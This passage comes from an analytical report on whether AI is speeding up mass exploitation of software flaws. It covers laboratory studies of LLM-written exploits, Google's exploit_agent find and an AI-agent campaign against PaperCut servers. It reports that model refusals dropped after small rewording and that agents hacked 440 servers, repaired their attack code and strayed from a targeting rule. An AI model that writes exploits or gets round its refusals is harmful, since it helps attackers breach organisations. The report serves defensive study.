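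The counts also depend on the age of the flaws. Google had at most eight months of attacks to count for each flaw, whereas attackers have had ten years to try a flaw from 2016. Recorded Future (2026) listed at least 70 flaws as actively exploited in August 2026, several times Google's monthly average, but its list includes flaws from earlier years, such as a 2022 flaw in a Jenkins plug-in. CISA applies a stricter standard. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) notes that CISA probably accepts evidence from only a few sources, so its list has reliable entries but is incomplete.

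If attackers try to exploit several per cent of flaws and investigators can confirm attacks on only one or two per cent, many more exploits are in circulation than are known to have succeeded. This fits the view that attackers had plenty of exploits, though some of the gap must come from break-ins that nobody noticed.

### What happens once exploit code is public

If exploit writing held attackers back, publishing a working exploit should start attacks that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Kenna Security, a company that helps businesses decide which flaws to fix first, reports in *Prioritization to Prediction v7* that attacks started 98 days earlier on average when exploit code came out before the patch. The company says it ruled out the other explanations.

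It is hard to tell from data of this kind whether published exploit code causes attacks. Researchers and attackers both prefer serious flaws in popular software, so code and attacks would tend to appear together even if neither caused the other. Sometimes the attack comes first, and somebody who studied it writes the code. A slow software maker can also create the pattern, since a late patch leaves more time for both code and attacks to appear before it. To separate cause from selection, researchers would need exploits to be made public almost at random, and nobody has run such an experiment.

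Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks in its 2023 sample. This is fairly strong evidence that attackers don't generally wait for public code, but the sample of 138 flaws, most of them zero-days, is neither large nor well suited to finding an effect on known flaws. Ransbotham and Mitra's study found that attacks spread faster after signatures became public, which suggests a real effect, but it has the same selection problem.

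Researchers were already publishing exploits quickly before AI could write them. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, followed 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164, or about 4 per cent. The median time to publication was two days and the average was 91. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* gives a median of three days and an average of about 21 for working exploits. The averages are much higher than the medians because a few exploits came out very late.

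The two or three days may not reflect how long the writing took, because whoever discovered the flaw may have written the exploit before telling anyone. Kenna Security's *The Flaw of Averages in Averaging Flaws* found that exploit code was public before the patch for a quarter of the flaws it sampled. An attacker who could copy these exploits had little to gain from a tool that writes them. Nobody published an exploit for the other 96 per cent of flaws in the study by Householder and colleagues, so an attacker who wanted to exploit one of those would have had to buy an exploit privately or write it.

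Some criminal groups evidently don't need public exploit code. Of 39 flaws that researchers linked to ransomware attacks in 2025, about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The gangs that used those flaws either had capable exploit writers or bought from people who did. AI would save these gangs time or money rather than supply a missing skill.

Better detection is a more convincing explanation for the recent fall in time to exploit than more researchers publishing exploits. When investigators find the first attack sooner, or trace it further back, the measured interval shortens even if attackers do nothing differently. Increased publication is a doubtful cause because the median was already so short by 2020 that it could hardly fall further, and Mandiant's finding suggests that attackers often didn't depend on public code.

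### What an earlier exploit is worth

Even if AI makes exploits available sooner, the number of extra victims depends on how fast owners patch. Published figures for patching speed differ as much as those for attacks. Gerlach puts the median time to test and install a fix at about 20 days. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* says most large organisations need about five months to halve their number of open flaws.

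If the number of unpatched machines halves at a steady rate, these figures give an estimate of what the gang in the earlier example gains by writing an exploit in an hour instead of two weeks. With a half-life of 20 days, about 62 per cent of the machines are still unpatched after two weeks, so the faster gang reaches some 60 per cent more of them. With a half-life of five months, 94 per cent are still unpatched and the gain is only about 7 per cent. Empirical Security's figure covers all kinds of unpatched flaws, many of them on machines that outsiders can't reach, so it probably overstates the delay in patching exposed servers during a publicised attack.

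Owners often patch flaws only after attackers have begun to exploit them. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* tracked 52 prominent flaws and found that owners were slower to fix 88 per cent of them than attackers were to exploit them. Attackers had exploits for half of the 52 before disclosure, when no patching policy could have helped. If the 88 per cent includes all 26 of those, it also includes about 20 of the other 26, which owners could have known about. Qualys sells patch-management software, and it chose flaws that attacks had made well known, so the share would be much lower for ordinary flaws.

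Attackers won most of these races over a four-year period that began before AI could do much of the work. Writing exploits faster would mainly have helped them win the few races that owners won.

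## Whether AI can turn an advisory or a patch into a working exploit

Dates and counts of attacks don't show whether a person or an AI wrote the exploit, but laboratory tests can show whether an AI system is able to write one. Researchers have run such tests since 2024, and the results range from consistent failure on complicated web services to success on nearly all of the flaws tried. The tests have defined success very differently, from crashing specially prepared software to stealing a secret from a running server.

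The tests also differ in whether the AI starts with an advisory, a patch or a published proof of concept. Botnet operators could already reuse published code within hours, so the claim that AI replaces exploit writers depends on what AI can do with only an advisory or a patch.

### From GPT-4 to the Linux kernel

Fang and colleagues (2024) started the argument by testing GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, on 15 known flaws in websites, container software and Python packages. They ran the model as an agent, meaning it could use tools such as a command line, look at the result and decide what to do next. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws when given their public descriptions, but only one without them.

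*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes in its account of earlier work that the agent's tools included web search. Critics objected that exploit code for many of the flaws was already online, so the agent may have looked up the answers. Finding somebody else's exploit and getting it to run is useful to an attacker, but people were already doing that with the phf script in 1996. The drop from 13 to one shows that GPT-4 could hardly find the flaws unaided. That matters less here than it may seem, because descriptions of known flaws are public and an attacker who uses them doesn't need GPT-4 to find the flaws.

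In August 2025 the researchers Weiss and Khayet tried to generate exploits from advisories and patches with an AI system, described in *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* on the valmarelox blog. The system analyzes a flaw's advisory and patch, then writes an exploit and a small application that uses the vulnerable package and serves as the target. It runs the exploit against the application and corrects both until the exploit works. Each flaw took 10 to 15 minutes and cost about $1.

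The two researchers had ten working exploits when they published, for packages in languages including Ruby, JavaScript and Python. They didn't report how many flaws they had tried, so their success rate is unknown. Commercial models at first refused to write exploits, and the researchers began with small free models on their own laptops. By the end the commercial models no longer refused, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the best results.

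Their hardest problem was that the AI wrote both the exploit and the test application it attacked. In one case, it put a bug of its own into the application and exploited that instead. They therefore also ran each exploit against the patched version of the package, since an exploit that still worked there had nothing to do with the flaw.

This check catches false successes, but it doesn't make the test application realistic. An attacker can use a flaw in a package only if some real application passes an outsider's input to the faulty code. Here, the AI had written the test application to do that. In the researchers' main example, a flaw in an encryption package, the exploit proved that the flaw existed but didn't include the guesswork a real attacker would have had to do next.

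*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), which appeared a month later, reports a success rate, which Weiss and Khayet's post does not. Its system, CVE-Genie, starts from a flaw's CVE entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software, and writes an exploit and a second program to check whether the exploit worked. It succeeded on about 51 per cent of 841 flaws, or some 430, for under $3 each. The researchers released the agents' full conversations and the finished exploits, which lets outsiders inspect the successes but also gives anyone several hundred more public exploits to copy.

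Liu, Zhao and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (October 2025). They tried 20 freely available agents on three flaws, then tested the best three agents on 80 real flaws in web software. The researchers had already built a vulnerable copy of each system and exploited it themselves, so they knew that every flaw could be triggered. According to the paper, people often need days or weeks to build and exploit such a copy for a single flaw.

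The agents did reasonably well on flaws in simple libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. They consistently failed on services made of several parts that have to work together. Often an agent ran its exploit code and nothing happened, because it had configured something wrongly or couldn't log in. When the researchers supplied incomplete login details, the agents' performance fell by more than a third. The researchers had excluded projects larger than 30 megabytes, so even the systems the agents failed on were small.

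Some of those failures wouldn't affect an attacker, because the victim has already installed the database, connected it to the application and got everything running. But an attacker who wants to test an exploit on a copy first still has to build the copy, and a login page is as much of an obstacle on the internet as in the laboratory. Mass attackers have always preferred flaws that need no login, and this evidence suggests that attackers relying on an AI system would have the same preference.

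The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is much harder to work on than most web software. It is huge, and a flaw may appear only after several operations happen in a certain order, or when two happen at nearly the same moment. Only one team solved the kernel task in the semi-final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and the organisers left the kernel out of the final.

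In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), Pu, Li and colleagues gave their agent only a patch, with no advisory or internet access. An ordinary program first built the kernel as it was just before the fix and started it on a virtual machine (a simulated computer). The agent could then read the source code, write and run test programs, and inspect the kernel's memory. It succeeded if it crashed the kernel.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max was tested on 100 flaws from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays people for exploiting Linux. At its most thorough setting, it triggered 56 of them in one attempt each, and repeated attempts on the rest raised the total to 64. Attempts, including failed ones, took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average, so each success in the first round cost about $7. A related model at a less thorough setting triggered 47, at nearly $10 per success, because it spent longer on the flaws it couldn't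 trigger.

Pu and colleagues also addressed the suspicion that the model was remembering published exploits. Its training data ended in September 2024, but it still triggered more than half of the flaws reported after that date. They checked the successful runs by hand and counted those in which the agent had cheated as failures.

Attackers usually can't exploit a kernel flaw directly over the internet. The test programs ran on the machine itself, so the agent was doing what an intruder does after a break-in to gain full control, much as the Iranian attackers did with Copy Fail. But the paper describes a delay that makes faster exploit writing especially useful to attackers. A kernel patch appears first in the main version of Linux, and the makers of Ubuntu, Android and other systems then have to adapt it to their own versions. That often takes dozens of days and has taken more than half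 a year. In the meantime, attackers can study the fix, but owners of those systems can't yet install it.

### From a crash to control

A crash proves that the agent found the faulty code and made it misbehave. To take over a machine, an attacker has to make that code misbehave in one precise way, usually despite protections such as a randomised memory layout. The exploit also has to avoid causing a crash, because on a live server a crash ends the attempt and may alert the owner.

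The kernel in Pu and colleagues' test was easier to crash than an ordinary one because they had switched on a detector that reports even the slightest memory error. Many such errors have no visible effect on a normal machine. People had already turned all 100 flaws into full exploits for Google's programme, so getting from a crash to a full exploit was possible in each case, but the agent didn't do it.

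Many web flaws need far less work after they are triggered. If an application can be tricked into running a visitor's commands, a request that triggers the flaw is very nearly the finished exploit. That is probably why writing exploits for web software looks so cheap in these tests. This matters for mass exploitation, which relies heavily on flaws in web applications and the control panels of network equipment.

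Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could turn flaws into working exploits in a hard case, the Firefox browser. The model had already found 22 flaws in Firefox during a project with Mozilla, the browser's maker. According to Chen and colleagues, hundreds of attempts at a total cost of about $4,000 produced two working exploits. Anthropic said that these worked only in a test set-up without some of the browser's usual protections.

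In April 2026 a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits under the same conditions, according to an event notice for VulnCheck on GovEvents, a site that lists events for US government staff. Opus 4.6 had found only 22 flaws, so the 181 are probably successful attempts, many of them on the same flaw. Still, the jump from two exploits to 181 between models released about two months apart is the best evidence that AI has begun to close the gap between finding a flaw and controlling the program. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own test, which used a browser rather than the servers that most mass attackers now target.

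Soon afterwards Niv Hoffman and Yair Saban, the founders of a security start-up, presented MOAK, short for "Mother of All KEVs". KEVs are the known exploited vulnerabilities on CISA's list. According to Resilient Cyber's *Exploited in Minutes*, MOAK needs only a CVE number. One agent collects material on the flaw, and others work out an attack, build a vulnerable system, attack it and judge the result. MOAK succeeds only if it retrieves a hidden piece of text from the running system, which is a much stricter test than making the system crash.

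Hoffman and Saban say that MOAK has exploited hundreds of flaws without downloading any proof of concept. The often-quoted time of 21 minutes is for a single flaw in React. People also credit MOAK with a 98 per cent success rate on known exploited flaws, but outsiders cannot check that figure because the founders have, responsibly, released neither the code nor any exploits.

Even if the rate is right, CISA's list is an easy test because it includes only flaws that attackers have already exploited. Researchers have also written at length about many of them, so a model may have learned how to exploit them during training, and a ban on downloads would then make little difference. MOAK's exploits for these flaws also give attackers little new, because attackers already had exploits for all of them. A fairer test would use flaws that vendors patched last week and that nobody has yet exploited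 in public.

Chen and colleagues at the network company Cisco asked 17 models to draft exploits and had another AI model mark the drafts against eight criteria. That model only read the code, which is a poor substitute for running it. Training on carefully cleaned examples raised a small free model's marks by more than 42.5 per cent, and with some filtering of its answers the model rivalled some commercial ones. An attacker can run a model of that size on private hardware, where no company can monitor or block its use.

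The refusals that slowed Weiss and Khayet also seem to have become less common. In Chen and colleagues' early trials, OpenAI's GPT-5 declined more than 82 per cent of simple requests for exploits. The later GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined fewer than 10 per cent after small changes to the wording. The researchers warn that these rates vary between runs and don't carry over to agents.

| Test | What counted as success | What an attacker would still have to do |
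|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Good marks from an AI judge | Find out whether the exploit runs |
| Pu and colleagues | A crash in a kernel with an error detector | Get onto the machine, then turn the crash into control |
| Weiss and Khayet | The exploit worked on an application the AI had written | Find real applications that use the package in the same way |
| MOAK | The system retrieved hidden text from a running target | Deal with unfamiliar settings, firewalls and alert owners |

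### What the success rates leave out

The 87 per cent of 2024, the 51 per cent of 2025 and the 98 per cent of 2026 can't be read as a trend, because they come from tests that aren't comparable. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers on AI agents in security and found that this is a common problem. With web search, Fang and colleagues' 15 flaws were probably easier for GPT-4 than a random flaw from the CVE list would have been, so the lower rate in 2025 doesn't mean that AI got worse.

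The costs are more informative, because they are low in nearly every test. Chen and colleagues put the number of new flaws at about 248 a day in March 2026. At $4 per attempt, having an AI system try all of them would cost about $1,000 a day. If half the attempts worked, that would produce 124 exploits a day. At that rate, it would take little more than a day to produce exploits for as many flaws as Google saw attackers use in the first eight months of 2026.

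Nothing of the kind has happened. Much of the difference must come from the choice of flaws, since the tests favour software with public code and flaws that somebody has shown to be exploitable. Many new flaws are in products that an attacker can't easily obtain, or would give an intruder very little. But even if only one attempt in fifty led to an exploit worth using, the total would be about 150 a month, compared with the 17.6 flaws a month that attackers began to exploit in Google's count. Either criminals were slow to adopt a method that researchers had published in 2025, or a shortage of exploits was no longer holding them back.

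Exploit code was plentiful even before the strongest models arrived. According to the GovEvents notice, VulnCheck's report for 2025 tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws, about twelve times the 884 flaws that the company recorded as newly exploited. But these counts overstate the supply of working code. Chen and colleagues found that published exploits often have incomplete logic or leave out essential steps, so somebody still has to repair them.

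The price of a single exploit may also understate what attackers pay. In September 2026 Google called the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. Any attacker can afford a few dollars per flaw, but an agent that continuously studies every update of many products costs far more to run. Some criminals get around this cost by breaking into companies' cloud accounts and selling the access. Help Net Security reports underground prices of between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens.

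### exploit_agent

Until the autumn of 2026, most evidence of attackers using AI to write exploits showed people asking a model for help. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a spying group linked to China that used Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write and debug exploit scripts. In the same September report, Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against live targets.

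Google changed its assessment on 16 November, after its researchers found a system called exploit_agent on a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after patches, looked for the flaw behind each change, wrote an exploit and ran it. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that the system worked around the clock and launched attacks without human approval. The system used several models, some through outside providers and some on the operator's own computers.

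People who hold the second view had predicted this process, and Google considers this the first known case. A person still had to build the system, choose which software it watched and supply the keys to the models, but no longer had to compare patches, write exploits and launch them for each new flaw.

Google did not show how well exploit_agent worked. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* points out that Google's report has no verified list of victims and no count of successful break-ins. Traces on the server suggest that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but they don't show how many of those sites the operator got into.

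Báo Hà Tĩnh's *exploit_agent* notes that Google hasn't shown that all the stolen data on the server came from exploit_agent's attacks, which weakens the data as evidence of what the tool can do. The same server held scripts for guessing passwords, planting back doors and removing rival intruders' back doors. An operator with those scripts could have stolen data from websites for months before using a language model.

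The project also appears to have been new, since a Russian comment in a settings file labels the keys to the AI models as being for an "exploit_agent pilot". Another comment, quoted in NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, is an instruction to enter the keys "here, not in the chat". That sounds rather like a chatbot addressing its user, so an AI assistant may have written part of exploit_agent too. If so, the operator perhaps needed less skill than the system's design suggests, but this is a guess from a single comment. The use of Russian doesn't establish where the operator comes from, as Cybersecurity360 notes.

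The material on the server includes an analysis of how one version of Spectra, a WordPress plug-in, controls access. The analysis shows that the system was examining a real, current product. By itself, it doesn't show that the system found a flaw in Spectra, let alone broke into every website that uses it.

Google's explanation of why known flaws suit AI raises another doubt about how much exploit_agent had to work out for itself. A search for zero-days covers an entire program, but an agent studying a patched flaw can concentrate on a few sources, which NTN24 lists as the versions of the code, the release notes, published security research and proof-of-concept code. An agent that starts from a proof of concept is adapting an existing exploit. RedTail's operators did this within hours, and TrendAI noticed no use of AI. Measuring exploit_agent's own contribution would require knowing how many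 of its successful attacks used flaws that had no published exploit.

Google's description of the better-known attack frameworks, such as ARTEX, suggests that live attacks lag well behind the best laboratory results. These frameworks find and exploit "low-complexity vulnerabilities", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. They are also noisy enough for defenders to spot fairly easily. Both limits would matter more to a spy, but neither prevents mass exploitation, since simple flaws in popular software have always been the main target and botnet operators don't mind leaving traces.

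Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, which means between February and May 2027. It has a commercial interest in that forecast, and *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, its announcement, goes straight from exploit_agent to an advertisement for Google's AI defence products. The discovery of exploit_agent is probably sound, because the researchers had the server's files, but that does not make the forecast sound. Google also reports signs that attackers may have used AI to prepare exploit code for the PaperCut flaws in August 2026.

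### The broken PHP exploits

When many people ask AI for an exploit at once, they can produce a large number that don't work. Hundreds of broken exploits followed the PHP patches of October 2026, and NTN24 says language models had probably written them. Google complained of AI-written exploits "that are claimed to work but don't".

The episode is compatible with tests in which AI succeeded half of the time, because the successful laboratory systems all had some way of finding out that an exploit had failed, and most of them could then try again. Weiss and Khayet's AI also produced convincing nonsense until they ran its exploits against the patched package. Someone who asks a chatbot for an exploit and posts the answer has skipped the testing that made the laboratory systems work. Anyone with moderate technical knowledge can set up a copy of PHP and test an exploit, so the people who posted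 these were presumably careless, or wanted attention more than access.

The PHP flaws may also have been unusually hard to exploit. Hundreds of failures on two flaws aren't enough to show which explanation is right, particularly as many of the posts may have been copies of one another or output from the same model. They also don't show that everyone failed, because a criminal would have needed only one working exploit and would have had good reason to keep it private.

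The flood of AI-written exploits made things worse for attackers who depend on copying. In the worm years, published exploit code had probably taken its author some work, which gave a buyer or a script kiddie some reason to trust it. An AI system can now write a plausible exploit in minutes, so that reason is gone. Attackers who can't test exploits have to try hundreds of duds on real servers, while those with a good test setup can discard the duds automatically.

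The exploits that didn't work also took up defenders' time while they were looking for signs of real attacks on PHP. This kind of distraction can keep people from noticing a working exploit.

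## Whether AI helps against varied targets: the PaperCut attacks of 2023 and 2026

Seven weeks before the broken PHP exploits appeared, an attacker had used AI agents to break into hundreds of servers running PaperCut, a program that organisations use to track printing and charge for it. The agents tested their exploits, repaired them and tried again. Attackers had already exploited a different PaperCut flaw in 2023, before AI agents could do much of this work. The two waves are the nearest thing to a comparison of mass exploitation with and without AI.

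PaperCut servers are also a fair test of whether AI can adapt an exploit to varied targets. They all run the same program, but some run it on Windows and others on Linux, and their owners connect it to other systems and defend it in different ways.

### The attacks of 2023

On 8 March 2023, PaperCut released a patch for a flaw that let an outsider get past the login and run commands on the server. Microsoft found that a criminal group it calls Lace Tempest, an affiliate of the Cl0p ransomware gang, was using the flaw by 13 April, about five weeks later. Researchers published working exploit code in the last week of April, and in early May Microsoft reported that two Iranian state groups were also using the flaw.

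CISA and the FBI warned on 11 May that a gang calling itself Bl00dy was attacking schools through the flaw and had stolen data from some victims and encrypted their systems. Education organisations ran about 68 per cent of the PaperCut servers in the United States that were exposed to the internet, although not all of them were vulnerable.

PaperCut's chief executive writes in *Behind the scenes* (2026) that much of the harm came after the first attacks, once enough information was public for other groups to exploit servers at scale. That fits the view that copying drives mass exploitation. The quiet weeks before 13 April are harder to interpret. Perhaps few people could work out the flaw from the patch, or few had thought to look at print software.

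Intruders in 2023 also seem to have followed fixed routines after breaking in. Darktrace's *Cutting Through the Noise* describes two attack chains that used the flaw. In one, the hacked servers fetched scripts and archives from an outside address, and in the other they fetched a single program from a different address. A script can repeat either routine on every server where that routine works.

### Attackers who came before the advisory

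The 2026 attacks began before PaperCut knew about the flaws. Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) dates a break-in at one of the security company's customers to 26 August. The intruder was active for less than two minutes and mainly checked which account and operating system the server was using. On the morning of 27 August, Australian time, a customer in education told PaperCut about a break-in. The company first checked whether the intruder had used an old flaw that the customer had not patched, but the server's logs pointed to a new one. PaperCut published an advisory that day and an emergency patch the next.

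The attackers had combined two flaws. One let an outsider change the server's settings without logging in, and the other let them use a changed setting to run their own code on the server. PaperCut withheld the technical details because it feared another wave of attacks like the one in 2023.

The details spread within days anyway. Researchers at the security company watchTowr found a way around the first patch on 28 August, so PaperCut issued a second patch that day and a third by 1 September. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) included a technical overview on 28 August, and Rapid7 added on 31 August that Metasploit had a module for the flaws. The notes for *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (2026), an episode of the SANS Internet Storm Center's daily security podcast, linked to the module as a public exploit.

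Attackers were quick as well. watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the company's decoy PaperCut servers recorded their first exploitation on 30 August and more than 1,000 attempts within days. The first attackers had used the flaws as zero-days, but those who attacked in the following week were exploiting known flaws with a patch, a public description and soon a ready-made exploit.

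### From an empty workspace to 440 servers

One of these later attackers relied heavily on AI. GreyNoise (2026), a company that runs sensors across the internet to attract and record attacks, had been watching the attacker's address since early July, when attacks on several other makers' equipment came from it. On 31 August the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began attacking PaperCut. The attacker ran AI agents through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

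| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker opens an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and PaperCut versions from before and after the patch |
| 15:54 | The attacker compares the versions, develops exploits and tests them on servers in Africa |
| 16:09 | A new tool that checks many servers at once lists 462 possible targets |
| 16:35 | The attacker builds a private laboratory with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
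| 18:39 | First commands run on a real victim, in Australia |
| 21:00 | The attacker confirms full control of that victim's Windows network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts, with 11 organisations broken into within 26 seconds and 78 within an hour |
| 23:12 | The total passes 223 servers |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in, for a total of at least 440 servers |

GreyNoise could name 395 of the organisations that owned the 440 servers, and these were in 48 countries. Of the servers, 98 were in the United States and 59 were in Britain. Schools, universities and other education bodies owned 204 of them. GreyNoise thinks this pattern reflects who buys PaperCut rather than whom the attacker wanted to hit.

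The 2026 attacker needed three hours and 55 minutes to get from an empty workspace to a first victim, while in 2023 five weeks passed between the patch and the first known attack. The two intervals measure different things. The 2026 attacker started four days after the advisory, when Rapid7's overview was already public, and both compared versions and searched for other people's exploits. GreyNoise doesn't report what the search found. If it found a good description, the agents were partly adapting known material, which botnet operators also do within hours.

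The 26-second figure is even weaker evidence about whether AI helps. A program that attacks many servers in parallel doesn't need a model to decide anything while it runs, and Slammer spread faster than that in 2003.

The attacker's follow-up was much less consistent. The attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 servers and deeper Windows secrets from 147, but became a domain administrator, with control over every account and computer in the victim's Windows network, at only 12 organisations. That took between five and 144 minutes, and seven minutes at one American high school. GreyNoise's timeline places the first of these takeovers in Australia, but its table by country lists none there.

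The low number doesn't show that the agents tried and failed everywhere else. GreyNoise found delays of several days between a break-in and full control, and attributes them to the attacker's inaction. The attacker had 440 servers and seemed in no hurry to use most of them, which fits the view that follow-up was the limit. However, GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access, so the attacker may have planned to leave the follow-up to others.

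### The 291 failures

The most useful evidence on adaptation comes from the attacker's files. Blackpoint, another security company, stopped an attack on a PaperCut server, traced it to the address that GreyNoise was watching, and found a directory there that anybody could open. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026) therefore describes the same campaign rather than a separate case.

The directory held target lists, several generations of attack software and a series of dated notes. The notes read like an AI assistant's. They record what it had finished, what was blocking it and what to try next, and they mention requests from "the user". One became a running summary, so that a new session could continue where the last had stopped.

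On 1 September the main attack program received 517 targets. A file from the same day sorts 291 failed ones by cause.

| What went wrong | Servers |
|---|---|
| The exploit reached its last step, but the expected output never appeared | 161 |
| The attacker's commands ran, but creating an administrator account failed | 60 |
| The server didn't accept the change to its settings | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
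| Other | 2 |

On 60 of the "failed" servers, the attacker could already run commands and failed only at the next step, so a "failed" server was not necessarily safe. According to the file, Windows denied permission on 19 of the 60, at least 17 couldn't reach the network's central account system, seven weren't running Windows, and two failed to look up an account. The other 15 had rarer faults or ones specific to a local set-up.

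Sorting failures this way matters because each cause needs a different remedy. Repeating a Windows command will never work on a Linux server, but a server that timed out may respond to the next attempt. RondoDox uses a fixed list of exploits, so it would have handled all 291 the same way before moving to other targets.

The attacker's software changed repeatedly in response to such failures. Some servers answered only over encrypted connections, so a revised version detected which type of connection each server used, and the next run completed the work on eight more servers. Later versions collected less data after security software blocked the attacker's tools and large transfers kept failing. If the original exploit was unreliable, the program could switch to the Metasploit module.

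Other repairs fixed ordinary software bugs, unrelated to differences between victims, that the attacker had introduced by building something complicated in a hurry. When many copies of the Metasploit module ran at once, they conflicted because they all tried to use the same network port. A check for success matched a phrase in the program's own instructions and so reported connections that had never opened. One earlier fix was lost when a new feature was added, and was restored after a later review. Someone still had to find and fix these bugs, which was traditionally a programmer's job.

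GreyNoise also saw a bug found and fixed automatically at 17:15 on 1 September, while the campaign kept collecting credentials. This is perhaps the clearest sign in either account that an AI system repaired the attack without waiting for a person.

### Why live failures say more than laboratory successes

A laboratory success usually shows only that an AI can exploit one prepared copy of a program. It is weak evidence that the same attack would work on a second server with another operating system, a more restricted account or a firewall in front of it. In the PaperCut campaign, one exploit was used against hundreds of servers that neither the attacker nor the AI had set up, and the files record how it failed and how it succeeded.

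This campaign has a list of victims, unlike exploit_agent, whose successes Google did not count. But neither company says on how many of the 440 servers the attack failed at first and succeeded after the software was revised, which would best measure adaptation. The attacker had reached more than 223 servers by late on 1 September and the other half by the next afternoon. Revising the software nearly doubled the total if earlier attacks had failed on most of the second half, but it added little if most of them were newly listed targets.

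Blackpoint found that new servers were entering the lists while the program retried old ones. The rate of break-ins is also inconclusive. The main campaign got into 78 organisations in its first hour, then slowed to around ten servers an hour for the rest of the day. The easy targets may have fallen first, leaving those that needed repairs, or the program may not yet have reached many of the servers.

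The encryption fix let the attacker complete the attack on eight servers, the largest gain that Blackpoint ties to a particular change. But the attacker may already have broken into those servers before the fix and been unable to finish the follow-up. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI can diagnose failures on unfamiliar systems and adapt an attack to them, but weak evidence of how many additional victims this produced.

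### What a script could have done, and where a person stepped in

Ordinary automation handled much of the attack. According to Blackpoint, fixed scripts attacked up to 200 servers at once, checked which servers were reachable, filtered them by country, tested for completed work and handled retries. A competent programmer could have written these scripts before AI.

These scripts handled large numbers of targets efficiently. The broadest target list held 4,107 internet addresses. Other scripts merged it with further lists, removed duplicates and checked each address for a response from PaperCut before the slower exploit ran. The retry loop could go through the unfinished servers up to 100 times, skipping completed ones. But retrying helps only if the fault is temporary or somebody has changed the program in the meantime.

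AI mattered most between these runs. Blackpoint lists the harder tasks as understanding why a run had failed, deciding whether it was worth retrying, changing the code and planning the next session. It infers from the wording of the notes and the constant revision that AI did much of this work, but accepts that the files don't show who made each decision.

The two companies differ in emphasis on how independent the AI was. GreyNoise writes of "hundreds of AI agents", and told SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026) that the "overwhelming majority" of tasks were autonomous, with only a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint says the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Both could be right if most tasks ran without a person but a person made the few decisions that shaped the campaign.

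Some of those moments are visible. At 16:04 on the first afternoon the software asked for permission to continue, and the first version of the mass-checking tool appeared five minutes later, so somebody had presumably agreed. The user also interrupted a long scan, which led to a list of improvements in the notes, such as shorter waits for servers that didn't answer and a quick check for PaperCut before the slow one. A person probably also chose PaperCut as the target, supplied the key to a commercial scanning service and decided which countries to spare.

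The list of countries to spare shows how hard it is to tell an AI's mistake from a person's. It had 28 countries, starting with Russia and China, yet 20 of the 440 hacked servers were in eight of them, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise attributes this to agents departing from their instructions, but doesn't know why they did. Blackpoint's files show that the lists changed during the campaign, and that a later instruction was to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. Those four countries had 16 of the 20 servers. The agents may have ignored the rule, or one of the many merged lists may never have gone through the filter, which could also happen with ordinary scripts.

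### Less effort, familiar techniques

Blackpoint concludes that AI's strongest effect here was to reduce human effort. The attacker needed no new kind of exploit. GreyNoise lists about two dozen publicly available attack tools in the attacker's collection, though the attacker didn't use all of them in this campaign. One route to full control relied on Windows flaws from 2021.

A skilled team could therefore probably have done the same, and another attack gives a rough idea of the work involved. At 02:51 UTC on 31 August, nearly 12 hours before the AI-assisted attacker opened the empty workspace, somebody exploited one of watchTowr's decoys and tried to install two back doors. A bug stopped the installation, but the intruder noticed within 20 seconds, fixed it and succeeded 52 minutes later. Someone at another address then explored the server by hand, with pauses that suggested a person reading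 the output, and stopped after apparently recognising the decoy. watchTowr doesn't say whether this attacker used AI, so the 52 minutes are only a loose guide to human speed.

A sensible person would sort the 291 failures into groups before fixing them, as the attacker's software did. The file's categories make nine groups, counting the five kinds of account failure separately. At 52 minutes per group, diagnosis and repair would take just under eight hours, compared with about 252 hours if the person spent 52 minutes on every failure.

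The real figure probably lies between these two, because one group can contain several faults, and a fix that works for most of the group may not work for the rest. A good programmer could plausibly have kept the campaign going, but could hardly have also built the laboratory, sorted the targets and entered victims' networks in the same three days. Two or three people with the right experience probably could have done all of it in that time.

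The saving still matters, because few criminals would assign several skilled people for most of a week to schools and small businesses that may never pay. But the campaign can't show that AI made anything newly possible. At most, it shows that one operator, or a very small group, maintained an attack on hundreds of differing servers with far less labour than this used to require.

### What ordinary defences stopped

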